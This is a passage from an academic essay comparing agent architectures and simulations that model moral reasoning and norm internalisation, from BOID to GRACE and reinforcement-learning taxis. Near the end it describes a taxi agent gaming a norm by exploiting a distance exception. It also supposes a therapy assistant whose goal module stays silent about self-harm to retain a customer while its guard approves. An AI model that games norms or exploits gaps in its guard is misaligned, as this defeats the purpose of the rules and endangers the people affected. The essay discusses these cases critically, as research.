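Broersen (2020), one of BOID's designers, later reached a conclusion close to Neumann's in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*. He argued that the architecture's morality comes from its obligation rules, and that the "real moral source" is therefore the programmer who wrote them. Since nobody can write a rule for every situation, he suggested adding a component with general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance.

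Pandžić and colleagues extended the BOID architecture to create BOID*. They consider someone who has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. The original BOID can rank helping the child above keeping the promise, but it doesn't represent the reason for that ranking. BOID* adds the purpose of each duty, such as saving a life, and a ranking of these purposes. The same approach could help with the Heinz dilemma if the programmer also ranked saving a life above respecting property. This is closer to settling conflicts by a general principle, but the programmer still supplies the ranking.

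Like the BOID agent, people do not invent all their values. Heinz may have learned from his parents that life matters more than property, and any chain of reasons has to stop somewhere. But Heinz could change his mind if someone gave him a good argument that he had ranked his duties wrongly. The BOID agent cannot consider such an argument because it does not reason about its priorities.

### Moving obligations into desires

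Neumann proposed that the program move a norm from an agent's obligations to its desires as the norm becomes more salient, meaning roughly that it matters more to how the agent sees itself. A diner who at first refrains from smoking because others demand it would come to want smoke-free restaurants herself. Neumann calls this transfer a technical description of moral autonomy. An agent that had transferred all its norms would have no separate obligations left, so he suggests that plain BDI agents might be regarded as moral agents, and BOID agents only as normative ones.

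Neumann recognised that this was only a framework and that someone would have to explain how the transfer works. He took part of the explanation from Kohlberg. When people decide what Heinz should do, they choose which of the competing obligations to adopt as their own. They may also replace a concrete rule with something more abstract, such as the value of life. He therefore wanted agents to form abstract values from concrete obligations. Dignum and colleagues had already separated norms from obligations in their architecture, but their agents do not work out the norms for themselves.

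Piaget's theory of learning suggests why this is difficult. He distinguished assimilation, in which a child fits a new experience into her existing way of thinking, from accommodation, in which she changes her way of thinking because the experience doesn't fit. A child who understands rules only as commands can assimilate new commands, but she needs a new concept to see that a rule might be an agreement between equals. A program that adds rules to a list can assimilate new commands too, but it can't form a new concept of what a rule is.

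Neumann also demanded that agents be capable of role-taking, because children cannot understand that a norm applies to them until they can see themselves as others see them. He regarded Boella and van der Torre's agents, which predict how others will react, as a first step. But these agents consider only whether they fulfil a role someone else has given them, not whether they want to be that kind of person.

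He also wanted agents to belong to groups. People adopt norms from their friends and colleagues, and from groups they admire but don't belong to, such as a political party. He thought modellers could add such groups fairly easily, since simulations already include social networks.

Emotions and a body would be harder. Neumann mentions that Gandhi advised the "untouchables" in his community not to react to insults, so that the people who insulted them would feel ashamed. BOID agents cannot feel shame and do not need affection or approval. They also have no childhood, which Neumann considers one of their main deficiencies. He cites René Spitz's studies of children in orphanages and Kingsley Davis's account of Anna, a girl who spent her first years with almost no human contact. Such children seemed unable to make up later for what they had missed.

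Some of these additions would make an agent more humanlike without making it more autonomous. For example, a BOID agent that felt ashamed of breaking rules would be a better model of a person who has introjected the rules, but it would be no closer to integrating them.

### Does it matter where the norm is stored?

Neumann concedes that Broersen and colleagues did not design BOID to model internalisation, so it would be unfair to call their architecture a failure for not doing so. His conclusion still applies to anyone who uses BOID to represent moral autonomy. Pandžić and colleagues explicitly aim to model autonomous agents and expect such agents to rely on their own judgement of values, so it is fair to ask Neumann's question of BOID*.

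More seriously, his transfer may leave an agent's choices unchanged. BOID's method of calculation uses only a rule's condition, conclusion and number, not the component it came from. Suppose the diner's obligation not to smoke has a lower number than her desire to smoke. If the programmer moves the obligation into her desires and keeps its number, the program goes through the same steps and she still doesn't smoke. If the programmer gives it a higher number than the desire to smoke, she smokes, and "integrating" the norm has made her less reliable. The transfer also doesn't help Heinz, because "save her" and "do not steal" would still conflict if both moved into his desires.

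Neumann's best reply is that the two diners might behave differently if their circumstances changed. Suppose a country repeals its seat-belt law. A driver who wore a belt only because the law required it may stop, while a driver who had made safety her own goal will continue. A modeller could represent this by deleting an obligation when society withdraws it and leaving desires alone. It would then matter whether the norm was stored as an obligation or a desire, but only because the modeller had added a rule about how obligations disappear. Even then, the two agents would differ in how durable their motivation is, and a lasting motivation need not rest on a good reason.

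A young woman indoctrinated by a sect would count as morally autonomous under Neumann's technical description. Suppose the sect's leader requires members to report any friend who criticises him. She hears the rule every day, everyone she respects follows it, and the sect is the most important thing in her life, so the norm becomes highly salient and moves into her desires. She now reports her friends gladly, without any threat of punishment. Yet she has never asked whether the rule is right, and the norm's transfer into her desires has changed her motivation without giving her a justification.

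Neumann could answer that salience is not the same as repetition. He says that a moral code becomes part of a person's identity through a cognitive process, which he connects with the power of judgement. According to self-determination theory, heavy pressure should also lead to introjection, not integration. These are good answers, but they mean that the transfer should depend on whether the agent has examined the norm and found reasons for it. The examination would then be the moral reasoning, and the transfer would only record its result. Neumann's suggestion for programming salience makes the problem worse, because agents would adopt a group's norms more readily the more their membership mattered to them. That may be a realistic model of conformity, but it would make the sect member more "autonomous" the more devoted she became.

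### Can a learning agent represent the harm done by sanctions?

Neumann argued that learning by reward and punishment cannot represent the finding that sanctions sometimes weaken internalisation. He is right about simple conditioning. Suppose a child enjoys drawing, and a program modelling her assigns each drawing session a value of 4 for the enjoyment. If she also receives a reward worth 3, the program gradually raises its estimate to 7. When the rewards stop, the estimate drifts back to 4 but no lower, so the program cannot explain why rewarded children later draw less than children who were never rewarded.

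An agent can do better if it also asks why someone is offering the reward. The economists Roland Bénabou and Jean Tirole (2003) built a model of this kind in *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation*. In their model, the person offering a reward may know more about the task than the person receiving it, so the offer can be bad news. Suppose a chore is worth 5 to a child, and the effort is a burden of 3 if the chore is pleasant or 6 if it is unpleasant. If she thinks both are equally likely, she expects a burden of 4.5 and does the chore unpaid. Now her father, who knows whether the chore is pleasant, offers her a payment worth 2. If she believes that he pays only for unpleasant chores, she will expect a burden of 6. She still does it, because 5 + 2 is more than 6. But when the payments stop, she refuses, because the chore is worth only 5 to her and she expects a burden of 6.

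These figures only illustrate the inference. In the full model, the child also has her own impression of the chore, so a father who knows it is unpleasant has reason to expect reluctance and may find it worthwhile to pay her. The model requires only that the child have beliefs about the chore and about her father's reasons, not that she have a body or a childhood.

This refutes a general claim that agents who respond to incentives cannot represent the harm that rewards do, but not Neumann's narrower claim about conditioning. He could add that the model explains the harm differently from Deci and Ryan. In the model, the child learns that the chore is unpleasant, whereas in self-determination theory the reward makes her feel controlled. The child in the model also never accepts or rejects a norm. In *The cognitive legacy of norm simulation*, Neumann (2012) makes the related point that agents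 who learn to coordinate because each of them gains by it may all end up following the same rule without needing to know that it is a norm.

### Does an autonomous agent need a childhood?

Neumann concluded that only biological embodiment and social embedding enable people to develop autonomous moral reasoning. The evidence from neglected children supports this for human beings, but not for every possible agent. Children usually learn to count and add before they learn to multiply, and many use their fingers, yet a calculator multiplies correctly without having done any of this. Moral reasoning might be different, perhaps because nobody can understand cruelty without being able to suffer. Broersen raises this possibility when he asks whether an agent must have feelings before it can attribute them to others. The studies of orphans cannot test this, because all the children in them could suffer.

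Neumann can fairly reply that he was writing about models of human societies. A simulation that is supposed to explain how people become morally autonomous must represent their development, whatever might be possible for other beings. He also accepts that other research questions call for other theories, and gives the example of economics, which mostly studies adults. A modeller who wants to know how morally autonomous adults respond to an unjust law could therefore start with adult agents and leave out their childhood. The agents would still need a way to recognise that the law is unjust and to act on that judgement.

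## Have later simulated agents come closer?

Neumann wanted an explanation of how a norm moves from an agent's surroundings into the agent's own motives. Andrighetto, Villatoro and Conte (2010) offered one the same year in *Norm internalization in artificial societies*. They started from EMIL-A, an agent that can infer from what others do and say that a norm is in force. They extended it so that it can come to follow a norm without needing sanctions, and called the new version EMIL-I-A ("EMIL Internalizer Agent").

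### How an EMIL agent takes up a norm

Suppose a driver moves to a town where cars give way to buses that are pulling out. She sees several cars brake for a bus, which could just be caution. Then someone honks at a driver who didn't brake, and a passenger tells her that people here let the buses out. An EMIL agent in her position can form three beliefs: that there is a norm, that the norm applies to the agent, and that people who break it get punished. The norm can affect the agent's behaviour only if the agent has the first two beliefs. The third usually provides the motive for obeying at this stage, though it is not part of the norm.

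She now compares costs and benefits. She estimates her chance of being punished from her own experience and from how many offenders around her go unpunished. In the published simulations, agents break the norm if this estimate is 30 per cent or lower. So far she is much like the driver who runs red lights when the police are lax.

The program also keeps a second number, the norm's salience, or how important the norm seems to be in the group. Salience lies between 0 and 1. In a version published in 2015, it starts at 0.5 when the agent recognises the norm, and the program then updates it with the following weights.

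| What the agent notices | Weight |
|---|---|
| It followed the norm itself | +0.99 |
| It broke the norm itself | −0.99 |
| Others followed the norm | +0.33 |
| Others broke the norm and went unpunished | −0.66 |
| Someone punished an offender without explanation | +0.33 |
| Someone punished an offender and said which norm he had broken | +0.99 |
| Someone stated the norm | +0.99 |

Suppose the driver gives way to a bus. Of the drivers around her, 60 per cent do the same, and 40 per cent don't and go unpunished. If the program weights other people's behaviour by these shares, the total is 0.99 + 0.60 × 0.33 − 0.40 × 0.66, or about 0.92, which the program scales down and adds to the old salience. If she had not given way, the total would have been about −1.06. Her own conduct therefore decides whether the norm gains or loses salience, and each time she obeys for fear of a fine, the norm comes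 to seem more important to her.

In the 2015 version, the agent internalises the norm once salience has reached 1 and the comparison of costs and benefits has given the same answer ten times in a row. The agent then stops comparing and complies. Andrighetto and colleagues say one reason people might do this is to save time and effort. A driver who has so far decided to stop at every red light gains little by reconsidering at the next one.

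The program continues to update a norm's salience after the agent has internalised it. If the salience falls to 0 and a rival norm for the same situation becomes more salient, the agent goes back to weighing costs and benefits. The agent can also break an internalised norm in an emergency. The programmer gives an ambulance's siren a salience, and if this is higher than the salience of "stop at red", the driver moves out of the way. However, other agents see this as an unpunished violation, so the norm about red lights loses salience if ambulances come by too often.

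### Tests of the internalising agent

Andrighetto and colleagues tested the agent in a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each simulation had 100 agents. Ten knew a norm of cooperation from the start and told others about it, and the rest were either internalisers or "strategic" agents, which repeated whatever had given them the best results. In one condition, punishment became impossible after step 600, about when the internalisers had internalised the norm. The more internalisers there were, the longer cooperation lasted. Agents that knew the norm but could not internalise it started defecting when the perceived risk of punishment fell below 30 per cent.

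In the more elaborate 2015 test, 50 agents offered one another computing services, such as storage, over a network in which a few agents had many connections and most had few. Sharing a service kept the provider busy for a while, so a selfish agent would use other agents' services and never share its own. A service also lost quality if too many clients used it at once. The two competing norms were "always share when asked" and "share only if you can still offer high quality".

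In the hardest condition, the circumstances changed three times during a run of 20,000 steps.

| From step | Circumstances | Norm that the internalisers adopted |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Services can take unlimited clients; requesters need high quality | Always share |
| 2,000 | Each service can take only three clients | Share only at high quality |
| 5,000 | Requesters now accept low quality | Always share |
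| 15,000 | Requesters need high quality again | Share only at high quality |

The researchers then mixed the internalisers with purely self-interested agents in different proportions, ten agents at a time. They measured the percentage of transactions in which a provider delivered the requested quality, averaged over 25 runs. This percentage rose in proportion to the number of internalisers. The self-interested agents constantly requested services and provided none.

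It is harder to say how much of this was due to internalisation. The internalisers in the comparison also knew both norms from the start, with a salience of 0.9, and punished agents that broke them. The self-interested agents had no concept of a norm and never punished anyone, because punishing would have left them worse off. A fairer test would have included agents that recognised and enforced norms but still decided by calculation. The earlier experiment comes closer, because its report describes how such agents behave when punishment stops. The researchers say that the market experiment does not show that internalisation saves computing time.

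Another result limits the claim that EMIL agents infer norms from conduct. When no agent knew the norms at the start, no agent came to recognise one, because none stated a norm or explained a punishment. If 10 per cent of agents knew the norms at the start, that was enough for others to recognise them. The model can therefore explain how a norm spreads only once an agent has stated it.

The researchers checked none of the market experiment's results against the behaviour of people in a comparable market. The weights have some basis in human data, though, because the researchers took them from a 1990 psychological study of littering and report checking them in a separate study with human participants. They acknowledge that the conditions for giving up an internalised norm still need testing in the laboratory.

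The Israeli day-care fines, after which more parents came late, seem hard to explain with EMIL-I-A. In the model, every punishment raises a norm's salience, and a higher risk of punishment gives a calculating agent more reason to comply, so fines should make parents more punctual.

### What has the agent internalised?

The researchers distinguish three depths of internalisation. At the first, which Deci and Ryan would call introjection, people follow a norm as an end in itself and punish themselves with guilt when they break it. At the second, the norm has become an ordinary personal goal. The researchers give the example of a vegetarian who gave up meat for ethical reasons and now avoids it because she has come to dislike the taste. At the third, people comply automatically, as experienced drivers do at a red light.

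On this scale, a norm can become more deeply internalised while the person becomes less aware of the moral reason for it. Self-determination theory describes almost the opposite process. A vegetarian who had integrated her norm would see more clearly why she doesn't eat meat, and her concern for animals would affect what shoes she buys. If someone persuaded her that oysters feel nothing, she might start eating them. The vegetarian who dislikes the taste of meat would have no reason to change her diet on hearing this.

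The researchers claim to have programmed only the first depth of internalisation, but the program contains no guilt. After ten identical calculations, the agent complies without calculating again, which looks more like a habit. The researchers list emotions and self-determination among the factors that may encourage internalisation, but leave both out of the program.

EMIL-I-A supplies the mechanism that Neumann's proposal lacked, and it can deliberate again about a norm it has internalised. But it deliberates about the risk of punishment, and it gives up a norm only when the norm loses its standing in the group. In a sect like the young woman's, it would also internalise the rule about reporting friends.

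### Agents that see a norm from their own position

EMIL agents that share a norm all understand it the same way. Kammler's doctoral thesis, *Modeling Norms for Social Simulations* (2025), starts from the observation that people attend only to the parts of a norm that matter to them. Suppose a city orders restaurants to remove half their tables during an epidemic. A guest may notice only that it is harder to get a seat, or that it feels safer to eat out. The owner thinks about her takings and may put tables on the pavement, where the order doesn't apply.

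Kammler calls this situated norm engagement. In his architecture, each agent has needs and values and works out how a norm would affect them. It can then obey the norm, break it or look for a way round it. In familiar situations the agent acts from habit, and it looks for another action if its usual one is impossible. A change in the norms triggers the most complex deliberation. This is a more plausible trigger than EMIL-I-A's, since people often start thinking about a rule when someone changes it, long before it has lost its standing.

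He demonstrates the architecture with simulated guests and restaurant owners in three scenarios. In the first, no norm is active. In the second, a norm is active and every agent obeys it, and in the third, agents respond to it in different ways. The simulation records how well the agents satisfy their needs, how many guests each restaurant turns away and how much money the owners have. Scenarios like these can show that one architecture produces all the responses it should, but data on real owners and guests would be needed to show that people choose between those responses for the same reasons as the agents.

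Kammler wants to help policymakers test rules before introducing them, so his model needs the right mechanism as well as the right totals. His agents also have values, which brings them closer to moral reasoning than EMIL-I-A, because a value can count against a norm that everybody else follows. However, the agent judges a norm by its consequences as seen from its own position, without the role-taking that Kohlberg found in Joan.

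### Learning norms from conduct alone

Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan (2024), in *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction*, built agents that can infer a norm without anyone stating it or punishing offenders. The agents act in a Markov game, a simulated world in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agents' actions. They collect apples, which grow back more slowly as a nearby river gets dirtier. A newcomer assumes that the others want apples but may also share some norms. If the others keep passing up apples they could easily take, a norm may explain why.

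The newcomer starts with 68 candidate norms and gives each a low probability. After every action it updates these probabilities by Bayes' rule, which multiplies the odds of a norm by how many times more likely the action is if the norm holds than if it doesn't. Suppose it gives the norm "do not pick apples on another agent's land" a 5 per cent probability, then sees an agent leave such an apple unpicked. If it expects this 90 per cent of the time under the norm and 30 per cent otherwise, the odds triple from 1:19 to 3:19, and the probability rises to about 14 per cent. After five more such observations, the probability passes 97 per cent.

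In the main experiment, three experienced agents followed five norms while a fourth, the newcomer, watched. The newcomer learned most of the norms within 300 steps, whereas agents that learn norms only by trial and error can need millions. The newcomer had trouble learning a farmer's duty to pay the agent who cleaned the river. The farmer often failed to catch up with the cleaner, so the newcomer tended to conclude there was no such duty.

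The newcomer also believed in many norms that nobody had adopted. It found 83 per cent of the norms in force, but only 32 per cent of the norms it was confident about were actually in force. Some of the extra norms were near-duplicates that followed logically from a real one. Others were accidental, such as a ban on moving when the river was more than 55 per cent polluted. The newcomer inferred this ban because the cleaners never let the river get that dirty, so it never saw anyone move under those conditions.

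Agents that started without norms could also converge on shared ones. When an agent tried out a rule it thought might exist, the others took this as evidence that the rule did exist. Many of the resulting norms were useless. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan attribute this partly to a built-in penalty for breaking a norm the agent believes in. The penalty also explains why agents comply when no other agent punishes them. It works rather like guilt and applies equally to useless and useful norms.

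Researchers have developed many other methods for detecting norms. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) surveys agents that ask their peers to confirm a suspected norm, infer it from sequences of actions, or adjust to a changing norm without starting again. These methods help an agent find out what a society demands, but an agent that reasons morally must also be able to ask whether the demand is justified.

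The closest successor to the apple experiment is *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which tests language models. It puts a newcomer into a simulated place, such as a café, where the other agents follow a hidden and deliberately arbitrary norm, like queuing in a zigzag or leaving by a particular door. Arbitrary norms make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering customs from its training. The newcomer has 200 steps to learn the norm, while a red cross marks anyone who breaks it. It must then complete new tasks without ever breaking the norm.

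The best language model managed this in 55.3 per cent of the test episodes. The models sometimes corrected themselves after receiving a red cross, but they learned little from watching others comply or get marked, and further training hardly improved this. The Bayesian newcomer had learned from others' conduct alone, but its programmers had given it a list of possible norms that included the right ones, whereas the language models had to think of the possible norms themselves.

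A perfect score in NormGym would be little evidence of moral reasoning. The norms have no merits to consider, so a model would lose points for objecting to one, such as the norm of queueing in a zigzag.

### Simulations driven by language models

Language models can also replace the hand-written rules in a simulation. The researcher writes a description of a person, usually called a persona, and the model produces what that person says and does. *Harnessing the power of LLMs for normative reasoning in MASs* (Savarimuthu, Ranathunga and Cranefield, 2024) proposed building normative agents this way. In its example, a child under three asks a care robot called Rosie for a large pair of scissors. Rosie consults a language model, finds that fetching them would break two norms, and asks for an alternative. It then offers to fetch safety scissors if the child's mother agrees, and stores the more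 specific norm for next time.

BOID could handle the scissors only if a programmer had written a rule about them, whereas Rosie can apply a general norm about children's safety to an object nobody mentioned. Agents of this kind could also explain a norm to one another, try to persuade others to adopt it, or ask why they were punished. Piaget and Kohlberg thought children develop morally through such conversations. However, Savarimuthu and colleagues describe a design that they did not test.

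In *Normative Common Ground Replication (NormCoRe)*, Deck, Allmendinger and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents argue about justice in a repeat of an experiment by Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer. In that experiment, small groups choose a principle for distributing income before they know who will be rich or poor. The human groups and the agent groups both preferred to maximise overall income while guaranteeing a minimum for the worst off, but the agents agreed much more uniformly. The agents' judgements also changed with the language model used and the language the personas were written in.

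The agreement with the human groups is weak evidence that the agents reasoned as people do, because the original experiment is famous and its result may well have been in the models' training data. The agents' uniformity is also a problem for anyone who wants to simulate a society, because people in real societies disagree about justice. And if an agent favours a different principle when the same person is described in another language, it is hard to say which version represents that person.

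### Why is validation harder?

Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, found that an even less relevant factor, the format of the persona, could change how agents behaved. Their agents played ten rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma with a persona that told them to act strategically and maximise their own payoff. The researchers wrote the same persona as ordinary prose, as a list and as a table. With the language model GPT-5.2, changing only the format shifted the rate of cooperation by as much as 76 percentage points, while the same change moved another model's rate by only 1 point.

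In Campbell and Fiske's terms, the three formats are like three methods of measuring one trait, so they should agree. When they don't, a researcher who has used only one format cannot tell whether the agents cooperated because of the personality she gave them or because of the format. She also cannot assume that a format that made no difference in one model will make none in another.

Critics had warned of this earlier. According to Ye and colleagues, Larooij and Törnberg's critical review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), argues that language models may make simulated behaviour more realistic but add new sources of uncertainty, including cultural bias, random variation, sensitivity to wording and the training that makes models agreeable to users. It is also harder to find out why a language-model agent complied. Researchers can look up an EMIL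 agent's salience score and the number of calculations it has made. A language-model agent can give a verbal explanation, but that is more output that needs checking.

Most existing validation checks whether a simulation looks realistic. Ye and colleagues want researchers to also vary the personas, the agents' memory, the rules of interaction and the network, and to report which results still hold. They ask for stronger evidence for stronger claims. Modest checks are enough when a simulation is only used to suggest a hypothesis, but using it to explain why something happens requires much more. The claim that agents follow a norm because they have reasoned about it is an explanation of this kind, so it needs the stronger evidence.

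Robustness across formats rules out some accidental causes of a result but does not identify the real one. Agents that cooperated in every format could still be doing so because their developers had trained them to be agreeable.

### How the designs compare

None of these researchers set out to meet the five requirements for autonomous moral reasoning, so the marks below are judgements based on how the agents work and what the experiments found. "Not shown" means an agent might meet the requirement, but the evidence so far cannot establish it.

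| Requirement | EMIL-I-A | Kammler's agents | Bayesian norm learners | Language-model agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complies without sanctions | **Partly.** It goes on complying when punishment stops, until unpunished offences wear the norm down | **Partly.** Its values can give it a reason to obey, but so can self-interest | **Partly.** Nobody punishes it, but it has a built-in cost for breaking norms | **Not shown.** Cooperation can depend on the format of the persona |
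| Settles conflicts by a general principle | **No.** It follows the more salient norm | **Partly.** It can judge different norms by the same values, which the modeller supplies | **No.** It fulfils obligations in the order in which they arise | **Not shown.** Groups can agree on a principle of justice, but nobody has shown that it guides their later choices |
| Revises or rejects a norm for a reason | **No.** It drops a norm that has lost its standing in the group | **Partly.** It can break or avoid a norm because of the consequences, but does not propose a better one | **No.** It changes its mind about which norms exist, and never about whether they are good | **Not shown.** It can state objections, but they may not be what changes its behaviour |
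| Chooses because of the reason it gives | **No.** It complies because of a score and a count, whatever the norm is for | **Partly.** Its needs and values produce the choice, but their names may claim too much | **No.** It complies because a rule is probable and costly to break | **Not shown.** It gives reasons fluently, but irrelevant details can alter the choice |
| Acquired the capacity through development | **Partly.** It takes up norms over time, but its way of deciding about them stays the same | **No.** It starts with an adult's needs and values | **Partly.** It learns which norms hold, from a fixed list | **Partly.** It learned from human writing, and learns little from watching others |

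Kammler's agents only partly meet the criterion of choosing because of their reasons, since the names of their values raise the same doubt as the name "fairness" did in Mercuur and colleagues' program.

The marks for the language-model agents are the least settled, because a new experiment could change "not shown" to "yes" or "no" without any change to the agents. More data would not help with the Bayesian learners. Their published program contains nothing that could count as a reason against a norm, so someone would have to add one.

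## Can a machine act on moral reasons of its own?

A machine that simulates moral reasoning may or may not be reasoning morally. A computer that simulates a clerk adding 17 and 25 does add them, but a computer that simulates a storm produces no rain, and moral reasoning could resemble either case. The difference need not matter for Neumann's purposes, because a model of a society only has to represent people who reason morally. It matters much more for a machine that will make moral decisions in a hospital or on the road.

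Gudmunsen (2023) opens *Artificial Moral Agency* with a 1980 passage in which the philosopher John Searle denies that running the right program could ever be enough for understanding. Searle accepts that machines can think, since he regards human beings as machines. But a program only manipulates symbols by formal rules. He argues that these symbols have meaning only for the people who write or use the program, so on his view a calculator that displays 42 does not know that 42 is a number.

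A shopkeeper can rely on a calculator because a sum can be correct even if nothing in the machine understands it. Part of moral reasoning seems to work the same way. Suppose a promise is a reason to go to lunch, a drowning child is a stronger reason to stop, and nobody can do both. A program that derives "stop" from those premises is correct. But a person who reasons morally also accepts the premises, and accepting a reason is more like promising than adding. A program can print "I promise to pay you on Friday", but that is a promise only if a person or a company takes responsibility for it.

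Gudmunsen thinks machines can have the beliefs and intentions that moral agency requires, because an internal state counts as a belief if it plays the right role in the system. People already apply this standard to companies when they judge, from how a firm gathers information and acts on it, that the firm believes its rival will cut prices. Gudmunsen also argues that moral agents need not be conscious, since people can judge whether a non-human being is a moral agent without knowing whether it is conscious. Searle could reply that a firm, unlike a program, has people in it who understand what a price is.

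This dispute is unlikely to end soon. It is easier to find out where a particular machine's reasons come from and whether the machine could reject any of them.

### Choosing a moral theory for the machine

One way to give a machine moral reasons is to write down a moral theory and have the machine apply it. Rautenbach and Keet (2020), in *Toward equipping Artificial Moral Agents with multiple ethical theories*, objected that earlier designs used one theory at most, which conflicted with the views of everyone who held a different one. They proposed a file format that can store many theories in three layers: a general template, base theories such as utilitarianism, and versions of a base theory adapted to one person, family or business.

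Each theory contains a list of principles. An entry might consist of "lying", the value "bad", and a note that the principle concerns lies told to others. Utilitarianism has five principles, one for each level of Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs. Users may delete a principle, such as the one about love, but may not add any.

Rautenbach and Keet describe how a machine could apply four moral theories to a case involving a runaway train. The train will kill five people unless an automatic system diverts it onto a track where it will kill one worker. The system reasons on behalf of the railway company.

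| Theory | Decision | Argument |
|---|---|---|
| Utilitarianism | Divert | Fewer people die |
| Egoism | Divert | Five deaths would hurt the company's profits more than one |
| Christian divine command theory | Do not divert | Diverting the train is direct killing, which God forbids |
| Kantianism | Do not divert | Diverting the train treats the worker as a mere means |

The Kantian argument is doubtful. Diverting the train would save the five just as well if the worker were not there, so his death is not a means to saving them. Storing the principle "do not treat people as mere means" in a file cannot settle this, because someone first has to decide whether diverting the train treats the worker that way. That decision is most of the moral reasoning in this example, and the people who wrote the table made it themselves.

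The machine's reasons come from the person or group it represents. In another of the paper's examples, a smart home detects that a husband is abusing his wife. If its owner has set it to reason on behalf of the family, it may call the police. If it reasons on behalf of the husband, it may protect him by not calling. Rautenbach and Keet do not let the machine change its theory while it is running, to protect against inconsistency. They also do not let it reason on its own behalf, because of the philosophical complications. Their scheme therefore represents somebody else's moral views, and at most the machine works out what follows from them.

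### Adding and correcting reasons in GRACE

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, start from individual reasons instead of whole theories. They criticise agents that combine practical goals and moral limits in a single decision procedure, since nobody can then tell which of the two produced a decision or correct one without disturbing the other. GRACE, short for "Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt", is a structure that designers can put around almost any AI agent. It has three parts:

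- **The moral module** applies explicit rules to the situation and derives which kinds of action are permissible.
- **The decision-making module** contains the original agent, which chooses a specific action that serves its goals and, as far as it can tell, belongs to a permissible kind.
- **The guard** checks the chosen action and blocks it if it does not.

A moral advisor outside the system can object to what the agent did and give a reason. The advisor might be a user, a committee of experts or a set of principles from a public debate. The rules follow the philosopher John Horty's account of reasons as defaults, in which a reason supports an action unless a stronger reason defeats it.

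Jahn and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary therapy assistant based on a language model. It starts with two rules, and the second outranks the first:

- **Privacy:** if information about the patient is sensitive, protect it.
- **Wishes:** if the patient expresses a wish, follow it.

A patient writes that he is going to the park and will hurt himself. Because his location is sensitive, the moral module permits only actions that protect it. An effective call for help would reveal where he is, so the decision-making module does nothing. The guard confirms that doing nothing discloses no information.

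The advisor now objects that the assistant should have reported the danger, because the harm was foreseeable. The moral module first works out which part of the system was at fault. If it had already required a report, the other two modules would have been to blame for the silence. But it had no rule about harm, so it adds one:

- **Harm:** if harm is foreseeable, report it.

The new harm rule has to outrank every rule that applied in the case the advisor criticised. Only the privacy rule applied in that case, so the harm rule now outranks the privacy rule but is not ranked against the rule about wishes.

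The patient then sends a second message that repeats the plan and asks the assistant not to intervene. All three rules apply. The harm rule overrides the privacy rule, but the assistant cannot both report the danger and follow the patient's wish, and the ranking favours neither. The moral module therefore permits either action, and the decision-making module chooses between them. It may consider its therapeutic goal, how real the danger is and whether an intervention would succeed. If it decides to phone for help, the guard can still block a call to a number that does not belong to an emergency service.

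The moral module helps determine the agent's decision rather than only justifying it afterward. If the patient's location were public, the privacy rule would not apply, and anyone could trace how that changed the result. The advisor can also correct the system by giving a reason, whereas a BOID agent's programmer would have to rewrite the rules or their numbers.

However, the hardest moral question in the example is whether to override the patient's wish, and GRACE leaves it to the module that pursues practical goals. If a company had trained that module to keep patients subscribed, it might stay silent to avoid losing a customer, and the guard would approve because following the patient's wish is permissible. If the advisor then objected, GRACE would also rank harm above wishes. The assistant might then report a patient who planned to run a marathon on a bad knee and wanted nobody to know.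 The advisor would have to notice this and supply another rule.

The agent inside GRACE could perhaps challenge a rule, but Jahn and colleagues insist that the advisor always has the final say. They claim only that designers can treat the agent as if it were a moral agent, not that it is one. One of them, Lisa Dargasz, has built two small demonstrations, one with a learning agent and one with a language model, but the full design has not yet been tested.

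Neumann saw BOID's separation of obligations from desires as a sign that its agents were not morally autonomous. Jahn and colleagues separate morality from the agent's goals so that people can inspect and contest the reasons. This is probably the right choice for a therapy assistant, but it means the reasons belong to the moral module and its advisor, and the agent that chooses the action need not accept any of them.

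### Pinocchio's conscience

In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one and gradually learns which choices bring the most reward in the long run. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* compares such an agent to the wooden puppet, who does whatever brings him rewards until Jiminy Cricket advises him. In the thesis's design, a judge takes the cricket's place and combines the views of several interested parties, each represented by a small set of rules called an avatar.

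In the main example, the agent is a self-driving taxi, and the avatars represent the taxi company and the police. One norm forbids stopping on the road. The company's avatar contributes an exception for taxis. The police avatar contributes an argument that defeats this exception when a car park within 40 metres has at least ten free spaces. The norm then applies, and a taxi that stops on the road receives a violation signal of −1.

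The taxi learns two numbers for every action, the expected total reward and the expected violations. Suppose a customer is waiting at the roadside near a car park with plenty of space, and the speed limit is 50 km/h.

| Action | Expected reward | Expected violations |
|---|---|---|
| Stop on the road | 100 | −1 |
| Drive on at 30 km/h | 40 | 0 |
| Drive on at 50 km/h | 60 | 0 |
| Drive on at 70 km/h | 80 | −1 |

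The taxi first discards every action that would cause more violations than necessary. It then picks the action with the highest reward from the rest, so it drives to the car park at 50 km/h. If it added the two numbers, stopping on the road would score highest, with 99. The thesis rejects adding them because a large enough reward could then outweigh any norm.

After training, the company can remove the avatars to keep each party's information private, and investigators can reconnect them after an accident to find out which norms applied. With the avatars removed, the taxi contains no argument about car parks, only numbers it learned while the judge was applying that argument. It may still respond to the relevant facts, such as by stopping on the road when the car park is full. An experienced nurse who immediately refuses to give a dangerous dose does not go through an argument either, but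 unlike the taxi, she once understood the argument and could return to it.

The thesis also warns that agents can learn to game norms. In the example, a taxi might discover that it can stop on the road 41 metres from the car park, where the exception still holds. A driver who understood why the police wanted taxis off the road would see that one extra metre makes no difference to the traffic.

A human operator may switch some of the norms on or off, but the taxi cannot reject one. The thesis states that agents in normative systems follow norms without re-evaluating them. One variant is more flexible and allows the taxi a small margin of expected violations in exchange for more reward. But the designer sets the margin, and the taxi uses it to increase its reward, not because the norm is bad.

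### What could make a learner's conduct moral?

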